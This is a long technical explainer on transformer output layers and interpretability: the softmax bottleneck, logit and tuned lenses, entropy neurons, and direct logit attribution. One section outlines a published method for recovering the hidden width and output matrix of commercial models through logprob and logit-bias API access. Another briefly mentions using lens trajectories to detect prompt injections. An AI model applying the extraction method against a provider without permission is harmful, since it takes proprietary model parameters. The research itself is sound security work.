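$W_E$ turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ turns vectors into tokens, but $W_U$ isn't the inverse of $W_E$, even when the weights are tied. Suppose the three rows in the example are also the embeddings. The embedding of "Lyon" is (1, 1), and multiplying that by $W_U$ gives logits of 3 for Paris, 2 for Lyon and −1 for banana, so the most likely token is Paris. If all the rows had the same length, each token's embedding would give that token the highest logit, or one tied for highest. An exact inverse would have to give 1 for the token itself and 0 for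 every other token, which is impossible when V is larger than d.

An inverse wouldn't be useful either, because the model has to predict the next token ("Obama" after "Barack"), not repeat the current one.

When the matrices are separate, they become very different. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input vector with its output vector in an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The average cosine similarity was 0.012, so the two were almost at right angles. Even after they fitted the best linear map from one matrix to the other, the average was only 0.574.

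A tied matrix is used for both input and output, and it seems to serve the output better. After a linear fit, the matrix of a tied OLMo-1B had a similarity of 0.719 to the untied model's output matrix and 0.525 to its input matrix. The two models were trained on different versions of the data, which weakens the comparison, but GPT-Neo and Pythia showed the same pattern.

Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to the output layer's stronger training signal early on. The signal is probably stronger partly because each training step updates the output row of every token, since every token gets some probability, but updates the input vectors only of tokens in the batch. When they increased the input's share of the signal during training, the bias towards the output shrank.

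### The softmax bottleneck

A model computes all V logits from only d numbers, which limits the combinations of logits it can produce. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) derives this limit for recurrent networks, and it applies equally to transformers.

Take any N contexts and stack their final vectors as the rows of an N × d matrix, $H$. The logits are then

$$L = H\, W_U^{\top}.$$

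Each row of $L$ is a weighted sum of the same d vectors, the columns of $W_U$. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows, so the rank of $L$ is at most d, however many contexts there are. To get log-probabilities, the softmax subtracts a number $z_i$ from every entry in row $i$, where $z_i$ is the logarithm of the sum of that row's exponentials:

$$\log p(v \mid c_i) = L_{iv} - z_i.$$

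Softmax normalization can add only one direction, the one that raises or lowers all token scores equally, so the matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1.

In the example, d is 2, and the row for Lyon is the sum of the rows for Paris and banana. Lyon's logit is therefore always the sum of the other two, as in 5 − 2 = 3. But this doesn't restrict the probabilities. Because d + 1 directions are enough for three tokens, the model can reach any three log-probabilities (up to the shared constant) with a suitable $h$.

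Restrictions on probabilities appear when there are more tokens. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) gives the example of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". If their output vectors form an exact parallelogram, then $w_{\text{king}} + w_{\text{woman}} = w_{\text{queen}} + w_{\text{man}}$. Taking the dot product with $h$ and then exponentials gives

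$$p_{\text{king}} \times p_{\text{woman}} = p_{\text{queen}} \times p_{\text{man}}$$

in every context. Suppose a text makes "king" and "woman" equally likely and rules out the other two. The ideal prediction is 0.5 each, but the model can't give both words more than 0.25, because the other two would then need more than the remaining probability. The vectors in real models form parallelograms only approximately, so the restriction is looser in practice.

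Yang and colleagues argued that natural language needs a high rank, because small changes in context change the predictions in many different ways and nobody knows of a few hundred basic meanings that could be combined to make all the others. They proposed a "mixture of softmaxes", in which the model computes several final vectors, applies a softmax to each and averages the probabilities. The logarithm of an average isn't a linear function of the vectors, so the rank limit no longer applies. On the Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus, this reduced perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters.

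Yang and colleagues saw this as support for their hypothesis, but a mixture of softmaxes changes more than the rank, and their networks used vectors of only a few hundred numbers. Most current models still use a single softmax.

The limit also affects some predictions much more than others. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that when d is at least 2, a model can give the most likely token its correct probability to any accuracy, whatever the vocabulary size. Any token can come first if, for example, all the rows of $W_U$ lie on a circle. When $h$ points straight at one row, that row's token has the highest logit, and a longer $h$ brings its probability closer to 1. Godey and Artzi also cite a 2026 result by Basri and Jacobs that extends the argument to distributions over several of the most likely tokens.

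This result shows what is possible, but not what training finds. If 200,000 tokens were evenly spaced on a circle, the logits of neighbouring tokens would differ by about one part in two billion, so the vectors would have to be extremely long to separate them.

Some arrangements of rows do make it impossible for a token to rank first. If a fourth token in the example had the row (2/3, 2/3), the average of the other three rows, its logit would always be the average of theirs and could never be the highest. Grivas and colleagues showed in 2022 that low-rank output layers can have such tokens, but rarely found them in real language models.

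### Recovering the width of a hidden model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the limit on rank to measure d in commercial models whose weights are secret. As one collects the logits for more prompts, the rank of the collection grows until it reaches d and then stops. When they tested the method on Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the rank stopped growing at 2,048, the correct value of d.

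In practice, rounding errors mean that the stretching along any direction is never exactly zero, so Carlini and colleagues used singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They looked for the point where these values drop sharply to almost zero.

The commercial services didn't return complete sets of logits, but some returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding a large bias $B$ to token $i$ pushes it into the top five, next to the token $R$ that was most likely already. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities that come back, then

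$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B,$$

where $z$ is the original logit. The softmax's unknown constant cancels because it is the same for both tokens. One request can do this for four tokens at a time, and measuring d takes only slightly more than d tokens per prompt, not the whole vocabulary.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 for the model ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for $1 or $2 each. OpenAI confirmed these numbers. The researchers also recovered the width of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI asked them not to publish it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, developed a very similar method at the same time and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

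Carlini and colleagues also extracted the output matrices of ada and babbage, for under $20 in total. They could recover each matrix only up to an unknown d × d matrix, because matching changes of coordinates in the final vector and $W_U$ leave all the logits the same. The final normalisation places the final vectors on a sphere, which $W_U$ maps to an ellipsoid. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* explains that fitting this ellipsoid leaves only a rotation or reflection undetermined.

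OpenAI and Google changed their services in response, so these attacks became harder or stopped working. Finlayson and colleagues argued that access to such outputs also has benefits. The set of logits a model can produce works as a signature that customers could use to check whether a provider has changed the model without telling them.

### Training through the output layer

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer's more serious effect is on training. For one prediction, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is

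$$g = p - y,$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. If the correct answer in the first example were Lyon, $g$ would be about (0.88, −0.88, 0.001). Training moves against the gradient, so it tries to lower Paris and raise Lyon. The layers below the output, however, receive only $W_U^{\top} g$, which has d numbers instead of V.

Corrections can be lost in this step. Suppose the output vectors for "king", "woman", "queen" and "man" form an exact parallelogram, with "king" and "woman" at opposite corners, and training should raise the scores of "king" and "woman" and lower those of "queen" and "man" by equal amounts. The changes to $h$ that would raise the first two scores then cancel exactly with those that would lower the other two, so no correction reaches the lower layers. Training can still change the rows of $W_U$.

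Godey and Artzi measured how much of the gradient is lost in this way in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models. The lost part had 95–99% of the length of the full gradient. The lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so their lengths don't add up to 100%. By Pythagoras's theorem, the surviving part still has 31% of the full length when the lost part has 95%, and 14% when the lost part has 99%. This agrees with the cosine similarity of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 that they found between the surviving part and the full gradient.

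Losses of this size are also about what one would expect from the dimensions alone. If GPT-2 small kept a random set of 768 directions out of 50,257, it would typically preserve about 12% of a vector's length. Godey and Artzi argue that an output layer could preserve more, since a fairly small number of directions contains 50–70% of the gradient signal, but that trained output layers don't favour those directions.

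To find out how much this matters, they trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All had the same transformer layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, but each model's output matrix was the product of two smaller matrices, which limited its rank to a value between 32 and 4,096. The model with rank 4,096 reached the final loss of the model with rank 32 after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth as many.

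Few developers would consider a rank of 32, though. Average benchmark scores at ranks of 2,048 and 4,096 differed by 0.55 points, which is noticeable but small. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the two bottlenecks, because a lower rank restricts both the predictions a model can express and the gradients that reach its lower layers.

Godey and Artzi tried to separate them with an artificial language in which every text is one symbol repeated. A model with d = 576 can express this rule for any vocabulary size. It learned the rule easily with 1,024 symbols but failed with 131,072 at every learning rate they tried. The number of examples per symbol also fell as the vocabulary grew, from about 40,000 to about 300, so the gradient may not be the only cause.

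A mixture of softmaxes wouldn't solve this problem, because the gradient still has to pass through d numbers on its way to the lower layers. Godey and Artzi tried several other remedies, such as an extra training objective that penalised misaligned updates, but all of them slowed training.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) did better by adding a second output that chooses an earlier position in the text and copies the token there. This gives gradients another route to the lower layers. At 1.7 billion parameters, models with this addition reached the final loss of ordinary ones 1.25 times as fast with full attention, and twice as fast when attention couldn't reach most of the text. Copying is useful in itself, since about 60% of the tokens in the training data had occurred earlier in the context. But predictions of tokens that weren't copied also improved, which fits the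 idea that the extra gradients help.

*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) replaces the output matrix altogether. It represents each token by a short sequence of codes that the model predicts one after another, so the vocabulary can grow without adding parameters.

In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) tested the older hypothesis that language needs a high rank. He took about 84,000 strings from the training data of the Pythia models and counted which tokens followed each one. He then fitted logits of rank 2,560 to these frequencies, choosing each string's vector freely instead of computing it with a transformer. The fit was far closer to the actual frequencies than the predictions of any Pythia model, including those with a larger d. This suggests that the rank of the output layer did not limit the models' accuracy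 on these strings.

This is compatible with a training bottleneck, since a good solution can exist without training reaching it. But Izzo's fit was also trained through a layer of 2,560 dimensions, so compressing the gradient doesn't always prevent a good fit. The fit was easier than training a transformer, because it could adjust each string's vector separately, whereas a transformer computes all its vectors with the same weights. Izzo also points out that Pythia made about 300 billion predictions in training, and that the low-rank structure may not persist over many more strings. The small gap between ranks of 2,048 and 4,096 suggests that, at the widths now in use, the bottleneck slows training somewhat but isn't the main limit on what models learn.

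### Directions that the output layer barely reads

When Carlini and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2 small, they got a width of 757 instead of 768. The discrepancy comes from GPT-2 itself, whose output matrix hardly responds to about a dozen directions in the residual stream. Whatever the model writes in those directions has almost no direct effect on any logit.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the last MLP of GPT-2 small contains a few neurons that have unusually large output weights and write almost entirely into these directions. Earlier researchers had named them "entropy neurons" because they change the entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens.

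They do this through the final normalisation. Suppose the residual stream in the Paris example has a third coordinate that $W_U$ ignores, so the vector is (2, 1, 0), and suppose normalisation scales every vector to length $\sqrt{5}$, the length of this one. If a neuron adds 3.87 to the third coordinate, the vector becomes (2, 1, 3.87), which is twice as long. Normalisation then halves all three coordinates, and the logits become 2.5, 1.5 and −1. The probability of Paris falls from 0.88 to 0.72, as it would at a temperature of 2, and Paris remains the most likely token. A model can therefore adjust its temperature from one token to the next.

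To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in the loss, then repeated the test with the scale of the normalisation held fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons. For the six entropy neurons they selected, it removed most of the effect in some cases, which showed that much of these neurons' influence came from changing the scale. They also found entropy neurons in several other model families. The largest model was LLaMA2 7B, from 2023, where removing these neurons changed the entropy considerably but rarely changed which token was most likely.

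Stolfo and colleagues also studied repeated text, where induction heads make a model confident that the repetition will continue. Entropy neurons lowered that confidence, which limits the loss when the repetition ends. A second group, which they called token frequency neurons, adjusts confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text, which are a reasonable guess when the context gives little information.

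The directions to which $W_U$ responds most strongly are easier to find but harder to interpret. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) computes them for three open models. In gpt-oss-120b, the strongest direction favours punctuation and common words such as "and" and "the". In Gemma-2-2B, it favours old English spellings with the long s, which printers stopped using around 1800. Miyashita takes such directions as a guide to what a model is most likely to write, but $W_U$ alone can't show how often the final vector points in any of them. A strong direction may also raise many logits by similar amounts, which has little effect on the probabilities.

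The opposite problem arises with the entropy neurons, whose output is almost zero after multiplication by $W_U$. A method that ignored the normalisation would therefore rank them among the least important neurons in the layer.

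## Reading middle layers with the output matrix (from 2020)

The output layer normally receives only the last vector at each position. But every earlier vector in the residual stream has the same number of entries, so one can multiply those by $W_U$ too. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and called the method the logit lens. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, then

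$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\, \text{Norm}(h_\ell),$$

where Norm is the model's final normalisation.

In the earlier example, the rows of $W_U$ are (2, 1) for Paris, (1, 1) for Lyon and (−1, 0) for banana, and normalisation scales every vector to length $\sqrt{5}$. Suppose the vector at "is" in "The capital of France is" is (−1, 3) halfway through the network. Normalisation turns it into about (−0.71, 2.12), and the lens gives Lyon a probability of 0.50 and Paris and banana 0.25 each. If the remaining layers add (3, −2), the final vector is (2, 1), and the model predicts Paris with a probability of 0.88.

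nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per vector, while it processed part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the first layers, the top token was sometimes nonsense and sometimes a word of the right type. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" for a while, but the model's final prediction was a comma (the correct word was "billion"). In most cases, the token that finished first was already near the top of the ranking by the middle layers.

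These readouts suggested that a transformer forms a rough prediction early and then refines it layer by layer. nostalgebraist had expected a more gradual change, with early layers that still looked like the input token and late layers that looked like the prediction. Because GPT-2 uses tied weights, a token's bare embedding reads out as that token, but after a single layer the input token no longer ranked first. A commenter pointed out that the first measure of this change exaggerated it. By a second measure, the input token was still partly visible, often ranking in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257.

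One prompt repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the lens's ranking only in the last few layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, because the repetition is obvious from the text. Induction heads probably explain the delay, since the lens can't detect the word at the last position until a head has copied it there.

### Why it works, and where it fails

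The lens depends on the fact that layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, point out. If $u_{\ell+1}, \dots, u_L$ are the vectors that the remaining layers add, the model's actual logits are

$$W_U\, \text{Norm}(h_\ell + u_{\ell+1} + \dots + u_L).$$

The logit lens leaves out all the $u$ terms. The result is sensible if the later layers make modest corrections and the middle layers already use the directions that $W_U$ responds to.

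The architecture doesn't guarantee the second condition. A network could rotate its vectors by 90 degrees in the middle layers and rotate them back at the end without changing its predictions. The vector (2, 1) would then appear as (−1, 2), and the lens would give Lyon and banana equal scores and put Paris last. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why trained networks tend not to do this. A layer that adds nothing leaves the vector as it was, so keeping the same directions is easy to learn. Training also usually penalises the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. For example, the penalty is 10 for ten weights of 1 but 100 for one weight of 10.

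Some models don't follow this tendency. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. This was true even with a 2021 variant that first passes the middle vector through the model's last layer. For BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a prediction of the next one.

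The lens was also systematically biased towards some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many texts and compared the averages with those of the final layer, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are equal. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. It would be 4 bits if, for example, the lens gave every token that the model predicts a sixteenth of its correct average probability and gave the rest to tokens the model never predicts. The final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times larger than the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits on this measure.

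This bias fits poorly with the idea that the readouts are successive guesses, because good guesses shouldn't change in a predictable direction. If a middle layer always gives "the" too little probability, anyone who knows this can correct the guess without running another layer.

Belrose and colleagues give two causes. First, the lens omits what the later layers add, which may be far from zero on average. Second, the directions that carry information drift from layer to layer, and a few coordinates can vary enormously in some layers but not in others. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, two such coordinates appear at layer 4. Like an entropy neuron, a large coordinate can distort a readout through the normalisation even if $W_U$ ignores it.

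### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both causes with a learned map for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\, \text{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ can represent what the later layers add on average. In the Paris example, if they added (3, −2) to every prompt's vector, setting $b_\ell$ to (3, −2) would change the readout from Lyon to Paris. The d × d matrix $A_\ell$ can undo changes of direction, such as the 90-degree rotation. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Training the maps for a whole model takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

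Belrose and colleagues tested models with up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens throughout, had much less bias, and gave plausible predictions from the early layers of GPT-Neo and BLOOM. A map trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss of accuracy, which suggests that the directions change gradually with depth. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a version fine-tuned for chat, so fine-tuning seems to have changed these directions very little.

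A trained map might rely on information that the model doesn't use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction that mattered most to the tuned lens, by replacing a vector's coordinate along a direction with its average value and measuring how much the lens's output changed. They repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found, then removed the same directions from the model's residual stream. At layer 18 of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a negligible one on the model.

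They also tested whether changing a layer's internal vector affects the lens and the model in the same way. They replaced the vector's coordinates along the layer's ten most important directions with those from an unrelated text. The lens's probabilities changed in a way that resembled the change in the model's final probabilities. The resemblance was stronger in later layers, and somewhat stronger for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

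### Can a lens give the answer too early?

A lens trained on final outputs can give an answer before the model has computed it. Suppose that after layer 10 the vector at "is" contains one direction for France and another for "the text asks for a capital", and that the model combines them into "Paris" only in layer 20. Training could make $A_{10}$ add 3 to the logits of "Paris" and "French" for the first direction, and 3 to the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" for the second. "Paris" would then have a logit of 6 and the other two 3, which gives it 91% of the probability among the three. The lens would show "Paris" ten layers early because it had learned to combine the two directions itself.

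Belrose and colleagues' interventions don't rule this out. Removing the France direction at layer 10 would change both the lens's answer and the model's, so the direction would pass the test. The experiment shows that the lens and the model depend on the same directions, but not that the model has already combined them.

The logit lens is less exposed to this problem because nobody trains it, though it misses whatever the middle layers store in other directions. (The Jacobian lens of 2026 takes its map from how the later layers respond to small changes in the vector.)

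Some evidence suggests that middle-layer readouts do more than predict the model's final answer. Halawi and colleagues found in 2023 that when a prompt contains wrongly solved examples, logit-lens predictions from earlier layers are often more accurate than the final answer. Belrose and colleagues found the same with the tuned lens in BLOOM and GPT-Neo models. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. A lens that only predicted the final output should also have been wrong. But the tuned lens was trained on ordinary text, so it may have learned to give the answer that usually follows such a question when reading layers where the wrong examples had not yet taken effect.

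### English words in the middle of Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens to test whether models trained mostly on English translate other languages into English internally. They gave Llama 2 prompts that had a single correct next token in another language, such as one asking for the Chinese word for the French "fleur". In the early layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had much probability. In the middle layers, "flower" was more probable than the Chinese word, which overtook it only towards the end.

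Wendler and colleagues suggested that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts shared between languages, and that these representations lie closer to English tokens than to tokens from other languages. They preferred this to the simplest interpretation, that Llama 2 works out the answer in English and then translates it.

A lens can't distinguish between the two, because it can only describe a vector using tokens from the vocabulary. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector stands for flowers, the second for English and the third for Chinese. Let the row of $W_U$ for "flower" be (2, 1, 0) and the row for the Chinese word be (1.5, 0, 1). The vector (1, 0, 0) means "flower" in no particular language, yet it gives the English word a score of 2 and the Chinese word a score of 1.5.

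In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues intervened on the model by moving vectors from one translation prompt to another. This let them change the concept being translated and the output language independently. They also averaged the vectors for one concept across several languages and inserted the average, which improved the model's translations. If the model needed an English word at this stage, mixing in other languages should have made the translations worse.

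*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) reported evidence that English plays a larger role. In French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences, words that carry a lot of meaning tended to appear in English first in the logit lens. Steering vectors computed from English text also worked better than those computed from text in the language the model was using.

These findings are compatible if the model uses shared concepts whose directions were shaped more by English text than by text in any other language. The averaging experiment is hard to explain if the middle layers contain English words themselves, so I'd give more weight to the shared-concept interpretation.

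### When does a model settle on an answer?

Belrose and colleagues counted the layers Pythia 12B needed before the top answer in the tuned lens stopped changing. On all 11 tasks they reported, questions that took more layers tended to be ones the model had learned later in training, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, two of the correlations were negative. The tuned lens results support the idea that harder questions take more layers, but the measured depth depends on the lens.

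In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) report a much more abrupt change. They gave multiple-choice questions to four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and used the logit lens to rank the letters A, B, C and D at each layer. On a test of common sense, Qwen3-4B's top-ranked letter was correct 26% of the time on average (about chance) before layer 25, and 87% of the time from layer 25 onwards.

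| Model | Layer of the largest change | Total layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 32 | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 32 | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 36 | 69% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 | 40 | 80% |

The "hard decision layer" was the same for nearly all of the four question sets. It also stayed the same when the number of options changed and, with one exception, after fine-tuning. But it is defined as the layer where the final answer's average rank improves most, so every model has one. The evidence for a sudden decision is the size of the jump and the stability afterwards, and both vary. Qwen3-4B hardly improved after its jump. Llama 3.1 averaged 63% on the common-sense questions from layer 18 onwards and finished at 80%, so a good part of its answers changed later.

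It's also unclear what happens at the jump. A model could represent the right answer as "Paris", or as the third option, well before it prepares the letter C for output. The lens would then do no better than chance until the layer where the model converts that answer into a letter. The jump comes in nearly the same place whether the questions test common sense or graduate-level science, which fits this explanation. So does the more gradual rise in accuracy when the options are labelled with Roman numerals. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that middle layers may represent an option in other forms, such as "second" for B, which they didn't count.

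They also suggest that developers could remove the layers after the jump. This might lower Qwen3-4B's accuracy only slightly on questions with lettered options. With Roman numerals, though, its accuracy averaged 57% after the jump and reached 77% at the end, so the later layers still improved its answers. In math word problems with free-form answers, the top token also tended to settle around layer 25, but the tokens ranked below it followed no clear pattern.

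### Keeping the later layers

The logit lens skips the remaining layers, and the tuned lens replaces them with a trained map. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) introduces the Geometric Lens, which needs no training and keeps the remaining layers but blocks information from other positions. From the chosen layer onwards, each position attends only to itself in every attention head, while the MLPs run as usual. The output layer then gives a token.

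The name comes from dividing the space of possible vectors into regions. At the output layer, each token's region contains all the final vectors that give that token the highest logit. An earlier vector belongs to a token if the remaining layers, without any further context, would carry it into that token's region.

Ma and Wolfinger object to training a lens to match the final output, since this assumes that a middle vector should mean the same as the final one. They argue that it may mean something different. In the 32-layer model Phi-2, after "The capital of France is", their lens ranked "Paris" without a leading space first at around layers 20 to 25. It gave " Paris" with the space, the token that fits the sentence, only in later layers. Neither the logit lens nor Patchscopes, which inserts the vector into a separate prompt, showed this change.

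They also used prompts about a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, followed by a sentence that asks for the city with the Louvre. Models usually answered with one of the two cities in the story. The tokens at layer 20 were right more often:

| Method | Phi-2, "Paris" prompts | Llama 3.1 8B, "Paris" prompts | Llama 3.1 8B, "Berlin" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 0% | 1% | 0% |
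| Logit lens | 5% | 7% | 1% |
| Patchscopes | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric Lens | 56% | 13% | 36% |

This is good evidence that the vector at layer 20 contains enough information to recover the fact. It doesn't show that the model had already recalled the fact by that layer, because the Geometric Lens runs all the later MLPs, and one of them may supply it. A method that does more computation between the vector and the readout is more likely to find an answer, but less able to show where in the model the answer arose. Ma and Wolfinger also left the tuned lens out of the comparison, and they haven't yet tested their readouts by intervening on the model.

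### What the scores contain besides the top token

Most studies look only at the highest-ranked tokens, but the scores can contain far more information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images of simple objects to three models that process pictures and text, and asked questions such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. They recorded the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, and trained probes to predict other facts about the image from these scores.

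For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe given only the final scores for "yes" and "no" identified the colour of the object in question 14% of the time, about chance for eight colours. A probe given the trajectory of those two scores was right 62% of the time, and one given the full residual-stream vector at the best layer was right 85% of the time. The trajectory also contained information about how many other objects were in the image, which no question had mentioned. Probes estimating that number were off by an average of 1.78 using the final scores, 1.13 using the trajectory and 0.60 using the full vector.

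But a trajectory has two numbers for every layer, so comparing it with only two final scores partly reflects this difference in size. When Fedzechkina and colleagues gave the probe as many of the highest final logits as there were numbers in the trajectory, it identified the colour 85% of the time and had an average error of 1.27 on the number of other objects. So the final logits still contain much of this information, spread over tokens unrelated to the answer. The trajectory retained somewhat more about the rest of the image.

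Belrose and colleagues had already used trajectories to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to make a model misbehave. On five of nine tasks, a detector trained only on the trajectories of normal prompts identified the manipulated ones almost perfectly. But a simpler detector that used the middle-layer vector directly did just as well on those five tasks, and the trajectory detector did better on only one of the nine.

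### From a readout to a claim about the model

A lens readout, like a successful probe, doesn't prove that the model uses the information it shows, or that a middle layer has finished computing an answer. Information can also be present without appearing in the readout, because it is at another position, lies in a direction that the lens doesn't detect, or concerns something the vocabulary has no token for.

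Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, could check readouts against known intermediate answers. They studied small looped transformers, which run the same three layers repeatedly, on an artificial task. The model gets a starting item and a list of relations, such as "A's neighbour's teacher", and must follow the relations one at a time. Training rewards only the final answer.

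In one of their models, the logit lens at the answer position gave the correct intermediate item after every loop, even for inputs longer than any in training. Liang and colleagues then replaced the vector at that position with one from another example. The model applied the original example's next relation to the other example's item, which confirms that it was using the item the lens had shown. This model is a favourable case for the lens because the same layers produce both the intermediate and final vectors.

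After the same model applied a relation, the vector at that relation's position changed. The vector still contained the relation, but the model could no longer select it. When Liang and colleagues replaced a vector that the model still needed with this later one, the model took the correct step only 9.4% of the time. Adding a single direction, the average difference between vectors before and after use, brought this back to 93.8%, while a random direction of the same length made no difference.

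## Which components write the answer (from 2021)

A lens can show that "Paris" ranks first after layer 20, but not which attention head or MLP raised it. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so researchers can find this out for the final vector by splitting each logit into one contribution per component.

Write $h$ for the vector at the last position after the last layer, $e$ for the embedding there, and $u_c$ for the output of component $c$, which is one attention head or one MLP:

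$$h = e + \sum_c u_c.$$

GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so its $h$ is a sum of 157 vectors. The final normalisation divides $h$ by a number $s$ that depends on its length. Its learned constants are the same for every text, so one can fold them into the rows of $W_U$. If $w_t$ is the resulting row for token $t$, then

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{w_t \cdot h}{s} = \frac{w_t \cdot e}{s} + \sum_c \frac{w_t \cdot u_c}{s}.$$

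Researchers call each term the component's direct logit attribution. The terms add up exactly, as long as $s$ keeps its value from the actual run. Ferrando and colleagues also give versions for smaller units, such as a single neuron or the part of a head's output that comes from one earlier position.

Suppose that in the Paris example the vector before normalisation is (4, 2), the sum of an embedding and the outputs of one head and one MLP. Normalisation halves it to (2, 1), as before. The rows of $W_U$ are still (2, 1) for Paris and (1, 1) for Lyon.

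| Component | Output | Output / s | Paris | Lyon | Paris − Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Head | (3, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| MLP | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The last column is usually the most informative. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, so the embedding's contribution of 1 to Paris doesn't help the model choose Paris over Lyon. The head supplies three quarters of the difference between the two logits.

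### Paths from one token to another

The head's output is itself a function of what the head read, so one can trace the sum further back. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, a head reads bare embeddings, and its output is linear in them once the attention weights are fixed. Leaving out normalisation, the logits at position $i$ are

$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, (W_U W_O W_V W_E)\, t_j,$$

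where $t_j$ has a 1 in the place of token $j$ and 0 elsewhere.

The first term is the model with no layers, which is a table of which tokens follow which. Every transformer contains this direct path, and in larger models it seems to mainly cover the word pairs that more general rules miss.

Each entry in the second term amounts to a rule of the form "A … B, then C". If the text contains A and the current token is B, the head raises the score of C. Elhage and colleagues found the rule "Israel … K, then nes", which continues the name of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Other rules compensate for inconsistent tokenization. The tokenizer had a single token for "Ralph" after a space but split the name into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attended from "R" back to the complete name and predicted "alph".

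A second attention layer adds paths through two heads, described by the product $W_U (W_O W_V)^{(2)} (W_O W_V)^{(1)} W_E$. Each pair acts like one extra head that moves information in two steps. In small two-layer models these paths matter little, and most of the second layer's benefit comes from heads that change where other heads attend, as in induction.

The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In an attention-only model with GPT-2 small's 12 layers of 12 heads, a path can go through one of the 12 heads or skip the layer at each step, which gives $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, combinations. The expansion also can't continue through MLPs, because their output isn't a linear function of their input.

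### MLPs as memories

One can still split an MLP's output into one vector per neuron. If $k_n$ is the row of $W_{\text{in}}$ for neuron $n$ and $v_n$ is the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$, then

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_n g(k_n \cdot x)\, v_n.$$

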